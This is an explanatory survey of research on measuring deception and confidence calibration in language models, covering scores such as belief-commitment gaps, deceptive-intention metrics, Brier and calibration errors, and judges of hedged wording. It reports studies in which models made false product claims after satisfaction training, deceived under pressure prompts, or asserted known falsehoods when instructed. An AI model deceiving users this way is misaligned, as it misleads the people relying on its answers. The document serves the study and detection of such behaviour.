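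Suppose a model has credences of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 in four statements. If it claims that the first two are true and the others false, *r* is 0.95 and the index is 0.05. If it claims instead that only the first and third are true, *r* falls to 0.32 and the index rises to 0.68, because its claims are now only weakly related to its beliefs.

A model that always said the opposite of what it believed would also have an index of 0.05, since the formula drops the sign of *r*. Liang and colleagues intend this, because a systematic liar is not indifferent to the truth. A low index is therefore evidence of honesty only if *r* is positive. The formula also fails for a model that claims every statement is true, because there are no "false" claims to average. Such a model should score as highly indifferent, since its claims don't depend on its beliefs. The index describes a set of claims, so it can't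 score Reply A by itself.

Liang and colleagues tested the index on two small models acting as shopping assistants, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after training on user satisfaction. The index rose by 0.285 after the training (95% interval 0.216 to 0.355). When told that a product lacked the feature the user wanted, Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had it in 11.8% of cases before the training and 67.9% after. The models' internal estimates changed much less than their claims, so the training seems mainly to have made them less likely to report what they believed. Checking the claims against the facts would have detected the false claims, but not this reason for them.

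The index covers only explicit claims, so a separate language-model judge looked for misleading truths like Reply B. These became more harmful after the training. Before the training, a misleading truth was associated with a fall of 0.49 in a score for how well the user's purchase turned out. Afterwards, the associated fall was 0.89.

### Inconsistency on logic puzzles

MASK assumes that a model answers honestly when nobody puts pressure on it. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2025) questions that assumption by testing models on neutral puzzles about who can contact whom. The model reads facts such as "Lucy Young can contact Brenda Torres" and must say whether the first person in a chain can reach the last. The answer is yes in half of the puzzles and no in the rest, where one link in the chain is missing.

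Their deceptive intention score compares accuracy on the two kinds of puzzle. Models may simply prefer the word "yes", so the researchers also ask each question in reverse ("Is it true that Lucy *cannot* contact Alice?") and combine the results:

ρ = log √[ (P(yes | intact) / P(no | broken)) × (P(no | intact, reversed) / P(yes | broken, reversed)) ].

A model that is equally accurate on intact and broken chains scores 0. If it is right on 90% of intact chains and 60% of broken ones in both wordings, its score ρ is log 1.5, or about 0.41. A positive score means the model tends to invent missing links, which Wu and colleagues call fabrication. A negative score means it tends to overlook real links, which they call concealment.

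The deceptive behaviour score uses a follow-up question about a shorter stretch of the same broken chain. Wu and colleagues treat the answer to this easier question as the model's belief, because psychologists have found that simple questions are more likely to elicit the truth from people. If δ₁ is the probability that a model gets the full question wrong and the follow-up right, and δ₂ is the same probability for the reversed wording, then

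δ = √(δ₁ × δ₂).

Wu and colleagues explain that neither score is enough by itself. A model that sincerely but wrongly sees links everywhere would have a high ρ, and one that guesses on hard questions would have a high δ. They argue that high values of both are strong evidence of deception. Across 16 models, the rank correlation between δ and the size of ρ was above 0.69. Both scores generally rose with the length of the chain. Stronger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro began to contradict themselves at 20 people, while the weaker phi-4 began to do so at five.

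But an ordinary failure of reasoning could produce high values of both. A model might lose track of long chains and then assume that they are intact. It would get most of the broken chains wrong, which gives a high ρ, and then get the short follow-up right because that question is easier, which gives a high δ. Longer chains would make both scores worse, as in the results, even though the model never said anything it thought was false at the time. The scores measure a systematic inconsistency, and calling it deception requires evidence that the model had found the missing link before its first answer.

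### The belief-commitment gap

A speaker can argue hard for something they don't believe. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, therefore ask a model for two ratings of each answer it gives. Belief (*b*) is how likely the answer is to be correct, however persuasive it sounds. Commitment (*c*) is how firmly the model could defend the answer if challenged, whether or not it is true. Each rating uses ten categories, which the researchers convert to numbers from 0.05 to 0.95. The belief-commitment gap is

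Γ = *c* − *b*.

If the model in the supplement example reported a belief of about 0.20 in Reply A and a commitment of 0.60, the gap would be +0.40.

The main experiments used three open models: Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash. The questions came from three benchmarks: 100 ethical dilemmas from ThoughtCrime, 300 scenarios with conflicting motives from DeceptionBench, and 334 items from MASK. With some prompts, the models had to give a correct answer, either plainly or persuasively. With others, they had to give a false answer and state it plainly, make it seem honest, or express maximum certainty. Another model, GPT-5-Nano, flagged attempts to mislead, based on the question, the correct answer, and the tested model's reasoning and reply. Its flags agreed well with human annotators' flags, with an F-score of 0.916.

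The most informative cases are those in which the model was not asked to say anything false. On DeceptionBench and MASK, the average gap for Qwen and GLM ranged from +0.028 to +0.308 in responses flagged as deceptive, and from −0.170 to −0.001 in the others. This comparison leaves out GPT-OSS because it produced too few deceptive responses without being told to.

When the prompt did ask for a falsehood, the gap was often larger. On ThoughtCrime, Qwen's average commitment to its deceptive answers was 0.44 when it had to make them seem honest and 0.85 when it had to sound as certain as possible. Its reported belief stayed near the bottom of the scale, at 0.07 and 0.05. (Preference training can also raise commitment, as the section on training describes.)

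A model might report low belief in an answer only because it is still following an instruction to say something false. To test this, Asad and colleagues showed each model its answers in a fresh context, with only the original question. When the original prompt had been neutral, Qwen and GLM reported an average belief of 0.16 to 0.56 in deceptive answers and 0.77 to 0.81 in the other answers.

Commitment also seems to matter to readers. Annotators compared two deceptive answers to the same prompt without seeing the ratings, and in 78% of comparisons they said they would be more likely to follow the one with higher commitment. The two answers could differ in other ways, such as the quality of their arguments, so this doesn't show that commitment itself persuades people.

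Reported belief alone detects deception better than the gap does. On DeceptionBench, a randomly chosen deceptive response had a lower reported belief than a randomly chosen non-deceptive one 88% of the time for Qwen and 72% of the time for GLM. It makes sense that the gap works less well, since a model that cannot defend its lie would have low commitment and low belief, and so almost no gap.

Some of the difference in belief may reflect accuracy rather than deception. GPT-5-Nano had the correct answer and generally cleared responses that matched it, so wrong answers should be much more common among the flagged responses. A model that can often distinguish wrong answers from right ones would assign the wrong ones a lower belief even if it had given them in good faith. Comparing deceptive answers only with honest mistakes would remove this problem.

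### Whether consistent answers show belief

All of these scores assume that some of a model's answers show what it believes. In *Position*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue that many studies of deception need stronger evidence for such claims. They object that MASK and DeceptionBench measure deception through role-play, which makes it hard to distinguish from following instructions. Scale Labs reports that in most MASK categories, 15% to 25% of the pressure prompts directly ask the model to take a position that contradicts its beliefs. In the disinformation category, about half do.

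Models seem to distinguish asserting a sentence from reciting it. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". The models usually rejected these as assertions, but accepted them 40 to 53 percentage points more often when the speaker was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet. The models' written reasoning suggests that they were applying a learned rule about such sentences. These results make it more plausible that models treat MASK's prompts as scripts, but don't show that they do.

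A prompt may also change what the model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that a model is then not lying when it contradicts its earlier answer. Ren and colleagues tried to prevent this by excluding prompts that claim, for example, that new evidence has come to light. It is hard to be sure they succeeded, because they used neutral questions to measure the model's belief in a different conversation from the one where it made its statement.

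Agreement between annotators also doesn't show that a label is right. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with their automated system on 86.4% of them, but both used the same definition of a lie. Gupta and colleagues checked DeceptionBench, which has a reported 97.1% agreement with people, and found that 18% of its scenarios lacked facts needed to judge the answer. These missing facts also weaken Asad and colleagues' results on that benchmark.

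Consistency is also weak evidence of what a model believes. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models described their own traits consistently, with reliability between 0.8 and 0.95, but the descriptions fitted other models about as well as the models that gave them. Beliefs about facts may be different, since knowing the capital of France requires no self-knowledge. But asking a model how sure it is, as Asad and colleagues do, comes closer to asking for a self-description. They acknowledge that their ratings are not verified beliefs.

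Ren and colleagues responded to the role-play objection by asking GPT-4o, outside its assigned role, whether it had lied. Its answers matched MASK's labels in 83.6% of cases. This supports the claim that the model could recognise its statements as false, but it doesn't rule out role-play, because an actor would also admit afterwards that a line was false.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that models have measurable beliefs. Smolin and Wilder treat a belief as a hidden number that should predict what a model does. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in games of Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They asked 16 questions about each case. Some asked for a probability, and others for a decision, such as whether to test the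 patient.

From a model's answers to some of the questions, they inferred a single credence *z* and used it to predict the rest. For yes-or-no decisions, the prediction is

logit P(yes) = α + β × logit(*z*),

where logit(*x*) is log(*x* / (1 − *x*)) and each question has its own fixed α and β. The formula is deliberately simple, because a flexible enough one could fit almost any behaviour. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time. Adding a second hidden number brought no detectable improvement. The probabilities that these models stated were also fairly good measures of *z*, which supports asking for a credence directly.

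Less capable models were much harder to predict, so the result offers little support for measuring belief in models as small as those Liang and colleagues used. It also doesn't answer the role-play objection, because Smolin and Wilder gave the models no reason to lie. They showed that capable models act on coherent beliefs in ordinary conditions, but didn't test whether the same beliefs persist under a pressure prompt. They also found that a model's belief can change as it reasons, so a belief measured in one conversation may not be the one behind a statement in another.

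Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, distinguish three kinds of evidence for a belief: what the model says and does, what its internal activity shows, and whether researchers deliberately trained the belief into it. They consider none of these sufficient alone, partly because different beliefs can produce the same behaviour. Gupta and colleagues warn that detectors trained on a model's internal activity may react to villainous characters or role-play instead of deception.

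How much this matters depends on what researchers are claiming. Gupta and colleagues accept behavioural evidence for claims about behaviour, but ask for more evidence for claims about intentions or internal causes. Anthropic, which drew on MASK scenarios to build a collection of about 200,000 labelled examples, takes a similar practical view. If a model gives one answer to a neutral question, gives the opposite answer under pressure, and then insists on the second answer when challenged, something is wrong whether we call it lying or inconsistency.

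Some newer tests don't need to elicit a belief. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), a customer service agent has a private incentive to save its employer money, and a judge compares what it tells the customer with a record of the facts. The description of the incentive doesn't mention lying, so a false claim is harder to explain as obedience to an instruction. This method works only for facts that the tester can put in the record. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) goes further and assumes no beliefs. It scores whether a model holds back or qualifies its answers on questions near the limits of its knowledge. This score can identify a model that makes things up, but not one that knows the answer and says something else.

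## Scoring stated confidence against correctness

Researchers can test a model's confidence without settling what it believes. They ask it questions with known answers, get a confidence figure for each reply, and compare the figures with how often the model is right. This needs no listener, so it takes far fewer resources than the measures in the sections above. But the result depends heavily on how researchers obtain the figures and which formula they use to compare them with accuracy.

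### Three sources of a confidence figure

- **Stated confidence:** the researchers ask the model for a probability or percentage along with its answer.
- **Token probability:** the researchers look up the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens (words or word fragments) of its answer, although many companies don't release them.
- **Agreement:** the researchers ask the same question several times. If seven answers out of ten agree, the confidence is 70%.

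Early comparisons of these methods gave conflicting results. Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that stated confidence was better calibrated than probabilities they estimated by sampling. Xiong and colleagues found in 2024 that agreement among repeated answers worked better than stated confidence.

Such conflicts may arise partly because token probabilities depend on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers from five small open models on four sets of questions and changed only the text before each answer, keeping the answer and its stated confidence fixed. The average token probability was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The same answers therefore looked underconfident in the first case and overconfident in the second.

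The context also changed how token probability ranked the answers. A right answer had a higher token probability than a wrong one 57% of the time after the bare question and 76% of the time after the original prompt. The figure for stated confidence was 70%, so it distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than token probability did in the first context and worse in the second. The better measure clearly switched between contexts in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set.

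Token probabilities have a further problem when a model reasons before it answers. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, point out that once the reasoning has concluded that the answer is C, the model is bound to give C a high token probability, whatever doubts came earlier. Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, measured token probabilities after reasoning in seven open models. All seven were overconfident, and a right answer had a higher probability than a wrong one only 50% to 60% of the time, where 50% is chance.

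In the study by Michael and colleagues, models that don't reason at length stated their confidence as a multiple of 5% in 91% of cases. Calibration can depend on whether the model has just answered the questions. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, gave Llama 3 70B science questions in sets of ten. When it answered them and then estimated how many it had got right, its calibration error on expert-level physics was 45.6 percentage points. When it made the estimate in a separate prompt, without answering, the error was 16.7 points. But the separate prompt seems to work partly by lowering confidence on every subject. On college biology, where the model was right about 90% of the time, it raised the error from 5.0 to 17.1 points.

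### Five scores for the same 100 answers

The confidence in an answer is *p*, from 0 to 1, and *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

- **Overconfidence** = mean of *p* − mean of *y*. A negative result means underconfidence.
- **Expected calibration error (ECE)** = the sum over all bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |mean confidence in the bin − accuracy in the bin|. A bin is a range of confidence, such as 0.8 to 0.9.
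- **Brier score** = mean of (*p* − *y*)².
- **Logarithmic score** = mean of −ln(*p*) for right answers and −ln(1 − *p*) for wrong ones.
- **AUROC** = how often a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting as half (the discrimination measure from Steyvers and colleagues' experiment).

Lower is better for the ECE and for the Brier and logarithmic scores, and higher is better for AUROC.

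Suppose a model gives 100 answers. It states 95% for 50 of them, and 40 of those are right (80%). It states 80% for another 30, and 18 are right (60%). For the last 20 it states 60%, and 10 are right (50%). Its accuracy is 68% and its mean confidence is 83.5%, so it is overconfident by 15.5 points. Its ECE is

0.5 × |0.95 − 0.80| + 0.3 × |0.80 − 0.60| + 0.2 × |0.60 − 0.50| = 0.155.

For the Brier score, the 95% group contributes 40 × 0.05² + 10 × 0.95² = 9.125. The other groups contribute 8.4 and 5.2, and dividing the total by 100 gives 0.227.

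The table compares this model with two others that give the same 100 answers but different confidence figures. One gives 68% confidence for every answer, and the other gives each group's true accuracy.

| Stated confidence | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | Logarithmic score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, 80% or 60% | +15.5 points | 0.155 | 0.227 | 0.696 | 0.65 |
| Always 68% | 0 | 0 | 0.218 | 0.627 | 0.50 |
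| 80%, 60% or 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.202 | 0.591 | 0.65 |

Like the doctor who is always 50% sure, the model that always says 68% is perfectly calibrated but gives no help in deciding which answers to trust. It still has a better Brier score than the original, because the Brier score combines two things. For the original model,

0.227 = 0.218 − 0.016 + 0.025,

where 0.218 is the score for always stating the overall accuracy, 0.016 is the credit for putting more and less reliable answers in different groups, and 0.025 is the penalty for stating the wrong figures. The penalty outweighs the credit. A user who had tested the model could correct its figures and end up with the last row, the best of the three. Nobody could do that with the 68% model.

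AUROC depends only on the order of the answers, so correcting the figures leaves it unchanged. For the same reason, it can't show whether the figures are right. A model that stated 9%, 8% and 6% for the three groups would also get 0.65.

The overconfidence score has the opposite weakness, because overconfidence on some answers cancels underconfidence on others. If a model states 90% confidence for half its answers and 50% for the rest, and is right 70% of the time in both halves, its overconfidence score is zero although every stated confidence is off by 20 points. The ECE is 0.20, but it doesn't show the direction of the errors. Michael and colleagues therefore report both.

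The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Take 100 answers at 81% confidence, of which 71% are right, and 100 at 89%, of which 99% are right. With bins ten points wide, all 200 answers fall into the same bin, where mean confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so the error is zero. With bins five points wide, the error is 0.10. Narrower bins catch more miscalibration, but they hold fewer answers, so chance alone can make them look miscalibrated. For a perfectly calibrated model, a bin of ten answers at 70% will show an average error of about 0.11.

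The Brier and logarithmic scores need no bins, and both are proper scoring rules, so they reward honest figures. The ECE is not proper, as the 68% model shows. The logarithmic score penalizes near-certain errors more heavily than the Brier score does. A wrong answer stated at 100% adds only 1 to the Brier total but makes the logarithmic score infinite, which is why Band and colleagues rejected the logarithmic score. In the example, the original model does better than one that always states 50% on the Brier score (0.227 against 0.250), but slightly worse on the logarithmic score (0.696 against 0.693). A designer who is most worried about confident errors has a reason to prefer the logarithmic score, if the model never states exactly 0% or 100%.

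Brier scores from different papers may not be comparable. Ozaki and colleagues report values as high as 0.944 for a model with modest calibration error, which is possible only if they sum the squared errors for every answer option, not just the chosen one.

### Overestimation, overplacement and overprecision

Psychologists use "overconfidence" for three different errors, which Moore and Healy (2008), in *The trouble with overconfidence*, set out to reconcile:

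- **Overestimation** is thinking that you did better than you did.
- **Overplacement** is exaggerating how much better you are than others.
- **Overprecision** is being too sure that you know the truth.

A model can be underconfident by one measure and overconfident by another. Suppose that after answering 100 questions, a model estimates that it got 60 right and is 90% sure that the number is between 57 and 63. It actually got 68, so it underestimated itself by 8. Its score also fell outside its range, and if this happened on much more than one test in ten, the model would be overprecise. Suppose it also thinks other models averaged 50 when they averaged 75. It believes it is 10 ahead when it is 7 behind, so it overplaces itself by 17.

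You can't separate overestimation from overprecision using a confidence figure for a single answer because, as Michael and colleagues explain, being too sure of an answer is the same as overestimating your chance of being right. The 15.5 points in the example therefore count as both. Separating them requires questions like the one above, about a total score and the certainty of that estimate.

Moore and Healy found that on hard tasks, people overestimate their performance but mistakenly believe they are worse than others. On easy tasks, both errors reverse. Overprecision is more persistent than either.

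Studies of language models have mostly covered overestimation. *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, by Bittel, describes an experiment in which people and four models predicted how well they would do at tasks such as trivia and forecasting American football games. Both groups tended to overestimate their performance. Xu and colleagues found that three older models, like people, overestimated themselves on hard questions and underestimated themselves on easy ones, but the models' confidence changed less with difficulty than people's does.

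Xu and colleagues also report a score for overplacement, based on asking the models to answer as an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person. Confidence was higher for the expert and lower for the layman, though accuracy hardly changed, which shows that stereotypes affect stated confidence. The score does not show that a model thinks it is better than other models or people, because the "others" are the same model playing these roles. The formula also subtracts the model's own overconfidence from the overconfidence it shows in the roles, which is the reverse of the usual order.

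Don Moore is comparing people and models directly on all three errors in *Overconfidence in people and Large Language Models*, a study listed on the Social Science Prediction Platform. He had both groups guess how others had answered a survey, then estimate their own and others' performance. The platform took forecasts of the outcome until 30 November 2026. In an earlier study, *Overconfidence in people and LLMs*, Moore (2026) isolates overprecision by asking for a distribution of beliefs and checking whether it is narrower than the true one. Neither study has results listed yet.

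The three errors seem to be related in people. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026) found stable individual differences in each, with a common core. If models turned out to be similar, testing for one error would provide some evidence about the others, but for now a good ECE is no evidence that a model places itself correctly.

### How well calibrated models are

Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that large models were well calibrated about their own answers and that calibration improved with size, according to Calibration Ledger, a website that collects such findings. According to the same site, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in 2023, but less so after training on human feedback. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported that these two reasoning models had much lower calibration errors than earlier models on Humanity's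 Last Exam, a very hard test.

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. But these averages depend on the mix of questions, because overconfidence rose with difficulty. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from law school admission tests and mostly underconfident on easy science questions.

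Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, a test that varies difficulty without changing the type of question. Each question gives the model a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the person's age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official life tables give the true probability for each guess, so each stated probability can be checked individually. The models averaged 34% confidence on the 1-year questions, where the true probability was 10%, and 81% on the 20-year questions, where it was 92%. The five reasoning models were much better calibrated overall, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037, against 0.150 for the other six.

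This "hard-easy effect" can arise without any general tendency to overstate confidence. If confidence is a noisy guide to accuracy, it will fall too little on hard questions and rise too little on easy ones. The effect also means that a result such as "this model is 9 points overconfident" depends on the test as well as the model.

Tests of newer models support this. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked models 41 finance and insurance questions, three times each. The models had to find the answers in a folder that held either only the relevant documents or those documents mixed with many irrelevant ones. The table covers answers with a stated confidence of 90% or more.

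| Model and folder | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, relevant documents only | 94.5% | 94.8% | −0.3 points |
| Claude Fable 5, full folder | 93.5% | 88.9% | +4.6 points |
| GPT-5.6-sol, relevant documents only | 98.5% | 82.9% | +15.6 points |
| GPT-5.6-sol, full folder | 98.4% | 81.4% | +17.0 points |

Fable 5 looks close to calibrated in this band, but it was less reliable just below it. With only the relevant documents, it gave 20 answers with 80% to 89% confidence and got 65% of them right. Across all answers with a stated confidence figure, its overconfidence with the full folder was 7.7 points, compared with 18.8 for GPT-5.6-sol.

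On an easier chart-reading test by Sánchez, the order reversed, and GPT-5.6-sol was better calibrated. Both models were right 97.1% of the time. GPT-5.6-sol's stated confidence averaged 97.9%, less than a point above its accuracy, while Fable 5's averaged 89.3%, about 8 points too low. GPT-5.6-sol's stated confidence stays near 98% whatever the difficulty, so it is well calibrated only on tests where it is right about 98% of the time.

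These figures are rough because they come from only 41 questions. The margin of error on an accuracy of 83% could be as large as 12 points, so GPT-5.6-sol's overconfidence is probably real, but Fable 5's 4.6 points could be due to chance. Sánchez also found that the automatic grader had marked some correct answers wrong because of details such as date formats, which makes models look more overconfident than they are.

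In a larger comparison, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished four-choice questions. Some were about details only an eyewitness could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence would earn a Brier score of 0.1875, and five models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score, 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105.

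ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that accuracy and calibration are different abilities, because the most accurate model (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, at 82.7%) was not the best calibrated. Their own scores don't support this well. The two leading models tie to three decimal places, and the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. The signed gap is more informative, as it shows that Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) has stronger evidence for the same conclusion. When models filled gaps in proofs, Claude Opus 4.5 had an average calibration error of 0.13, close to the best result of 0.12, although its accuracy was only 41%.

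Progress is also uneven. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports that the model is more accurate than Opus 4.8 but makes up facts slightly more often. Anthropic also found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

### Whether models act on their confidence

A confidence figure matters more if it is connected to what the model does. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested for this connection in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, using 1,000 SimpleQA questions in a four-choice format. GPT-4o first answered all of them, and the researchers recorded its token probabilities and rescaled them to match its accuracy. They then asked the questions again with a fifth option, declining to answer.

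GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the time, and its earlier confidence was a much better predictor of when it would decline than the question's difficulty. It was as likely to answer as to decline when its confidence was about 77%. The prompt probably affected that threshold, because it included a warning that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

To test for cause and effect, Kumaran and colleagues changed the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B. They measured how its activity differed between questions where it strongly favoured an answer and questions where its preference for answering over declining was weaker. They then added or subtracted that difference while the model worked on new questions. The model declined 66.5% of the time when pushed towards low confidence and 7.0% when pushed towards high confidence.

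This shows that the researchers found something inside the model that controls whether it answers. The added activity may partly represent a readiness to answer rather than confidence, because the comparison used the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of declining. GPT-4o also used its confidence very inefficiently. Declining more than half the questions raised its accuracy on the rest only from 63.7% to 69.1%. Its confidence had an AUROC of 0.90, so declining exactly the questions it was least sure of should have raised accuracy much more.

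Confidence also doesn't guarantee that a model will stand by its answer. *Certainty robustness* (2026) measured how models respond when a user challenges their answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generally expressed more confidence in right answers than in wrong ones, but it was extremely prone to changing its answer when told it was wrong.

### Calibration and honesty

Developers often treat calibration as part of honesty. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists calibration alongside asserting only what the model believes and not creating false impressions. But a model can be honest without being calibrated, and vice versa.

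An honest model can be badly calibrated. If the model in the 100-answer example really has a credence of 0.95 in each answer it states at 95%, it is reporting its beliefs faithfully, and the miscalibration is in the beliefs themselves.

A calibrated model can also lie. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in each of 100 answers, but is almost certain, and correct, about which 90 are right and which ten are wrong. Its ECE is zero, although it has told ten lies. Its AUROC of 0.5 would show that its stated confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, but an honest model that couldn't tell which ten were wrong would get the same result on all five scores.

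Researchers would have to compare the stated figure with some other sign of what the model believes to tell these two models apart. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for 30 open models, using token probabilities as the other sign. Across individual answers, the average correlation between the two was only 0.135. Models trained to follow instructions also had a worse ECE for their stated confidence than the base versions, at 0.287 against 0.191. The weak correlation could mean that models misreport their confidence. It could also mean, as Kim and Kang's results suggest, that a token probability depends too much on the prompt to be a reliable measure of belief.

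A model can do well on factual questions and still be dishonest under pressure. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 had higher net accuracy on such questions than every other Claude model except Mythos 5. Yet it was more willing than recent Claude models to assert claims it knew to be false when it was instructed to and judged the harm to be low.

A calibration score gives almost no evidence about whether a single reply is honest. Suppose the model in the supplement example gives Reply A ("Yes, it relieves anxiety") and adds that it is 80% sure, when its credence is 0.20. In the 100-answer example, this reply would be one of the 30 answers stated at 80%, of which 12 are wrong. All five scores would be the same whether those 12 were all honest mistakes or included this lie.

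## Reading confidence from ordinary wording

Researchers have to turn wording into a number to score the confidence of an answer that states no percentage, such as Reply C in the supplement example ("It might help a little, I'm not sure"). This number is the answer's perceived confidence, which many papers call decisiveness. It comes from whoever reads the answer, whereas in Asad and colleagues' belief-commitment gap, the model rates its own commitment.

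### From wording to a number

The usual procedure comes from Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*

1. Split the answer into claims. An answer might state flatly that Barack Obama is a politician, then add "I think he was born in 1961", which makes one firm claim and one hedged one.
2. Rate how sure each claim sounds, from 0 to 1. Yona and colleagues define this as the probability that a reader would give the claim, judging only by the answer. People can do the rating, but a language-model judge usually does it.
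3. Compare the rating with either the claim's accuracy or the model's internal confidence.

Comparing the confidence conveyed by a model's wording with the model's accuracy tests whether the wording is calibrated. This requires an answer key and can use the same formulas that are applied to stated confidence, such as calibration error and the Brier score. Comparing the wording with the model's internal confidence tests whether the wording overstates or understates that confidence. This needs no answer key, but it does need an estimate of internal confidence, usually based on agreement among repeated answers.

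The table shows both comparisons for the main claim in each supplement reply. The ratings are invented, and the model's credence that the supplement works is 0.20, as before.

| Reply | Main claim | How sure it sounds | Gap from the facts | Gap from internal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | It relieves anxiety | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| B | People in one trial felt less anxious | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
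| C | It helps a little | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| D | It doesn't beat placebo | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

If the model's credence were 0.90, Reply A would still be 0.95 from the facts but only 0.05 from the model's internal confidence, so the second comparison can distinguish an honest mistake from a claim to which the model assigns low credence. Neither comparison detects that Reply B is misleading. Splitting it into claims leaves only its literal statements, which are true and have very high credence, so Reply B scores best.

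### How closely judges match people

In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) checked eight judge models against average human ratings of 800 texts of various lengths. They tried three randomness settings for each judge's output and kept the best result.

| Judge model | Correlation with human ratings | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
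| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.680 | 0.663 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.649 | 0.528 |
| GPT-4o | 0.639 | 0.620 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617 | 0.578 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.617 | 0.475 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.599 | 0.544 |
| GPT-5 | 0.554 | 0.534 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.514 | 0.544 |

Newer judges were not reliably better. The oldest Gemini model did best, and GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o.

Judges do much better on short answers with a single hedge (a word or phrase that signals uncertainty) than on longer texts. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash's ratings had a correlation with people's ratings of 0.884 on 300 such answers and 0.629 on 759 longer texts. The short test is also easier because the judge's instructions include sample ratings for common hedges, such as 0.689 for a sentence with "probably".

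Small changes in the set-up can matter as much as the choice of judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's correlation on the short answers was 0.436 when it rated them one at a time and 0.827 when it rated 20 at once. Yona and colleagues found that their judge generally agreed with people, but *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) retested that set-up on 300 hedged answers and found a correlation with human ratings of only 0.210. A different judge and prompt raised it to 0.665.

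The instructions that Gani and colleagues used also confuse assertiveness with probability. They ask how assertive a statement is, but the sample ratings reflect how probable the claim is. A sentence that gives a claim "little chance" of being true gets 0.129, although it is a fairly firm denial. Reply D ("Probably not") could therefore get a low or a high rating, depending on whether the judge rates the claim that the supplement works or the denial of that claim.

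A judge also has to read individual words as people do. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to turn 11 expressions into numbers from 0 to 100, ten times each, and compared the results with averages from 20 studies of people. The models put the words in the same order as people and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but rated the other words somewhat higher than people did. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for models and 37 for people. People tend to split between reading it as near 0 and reading it as near 50.

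In their abstract, Petridis and colleagues report a systematic upward bias for negative words such as "unlikely", but the evidence that these words differ from positive ones is weak. The models exceeded people by 2.1 points more for "unlikely" and "improbable" than for "likely" and "probable" (p = 0.05), and there was no significant difference when the models had to explain their answers. In the body of the paper, they call the asymmetry suggestive.

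They tested words in isolation, but a judge sees whole claims. Belém and colleagues found that models read the same expression as more confident when they believe the statement it is attached to. People do this too, but much less. A judge with this bias would give false claims lower confidence ratings than readers would, hiding some of the overconfidence it is supposed to detect.

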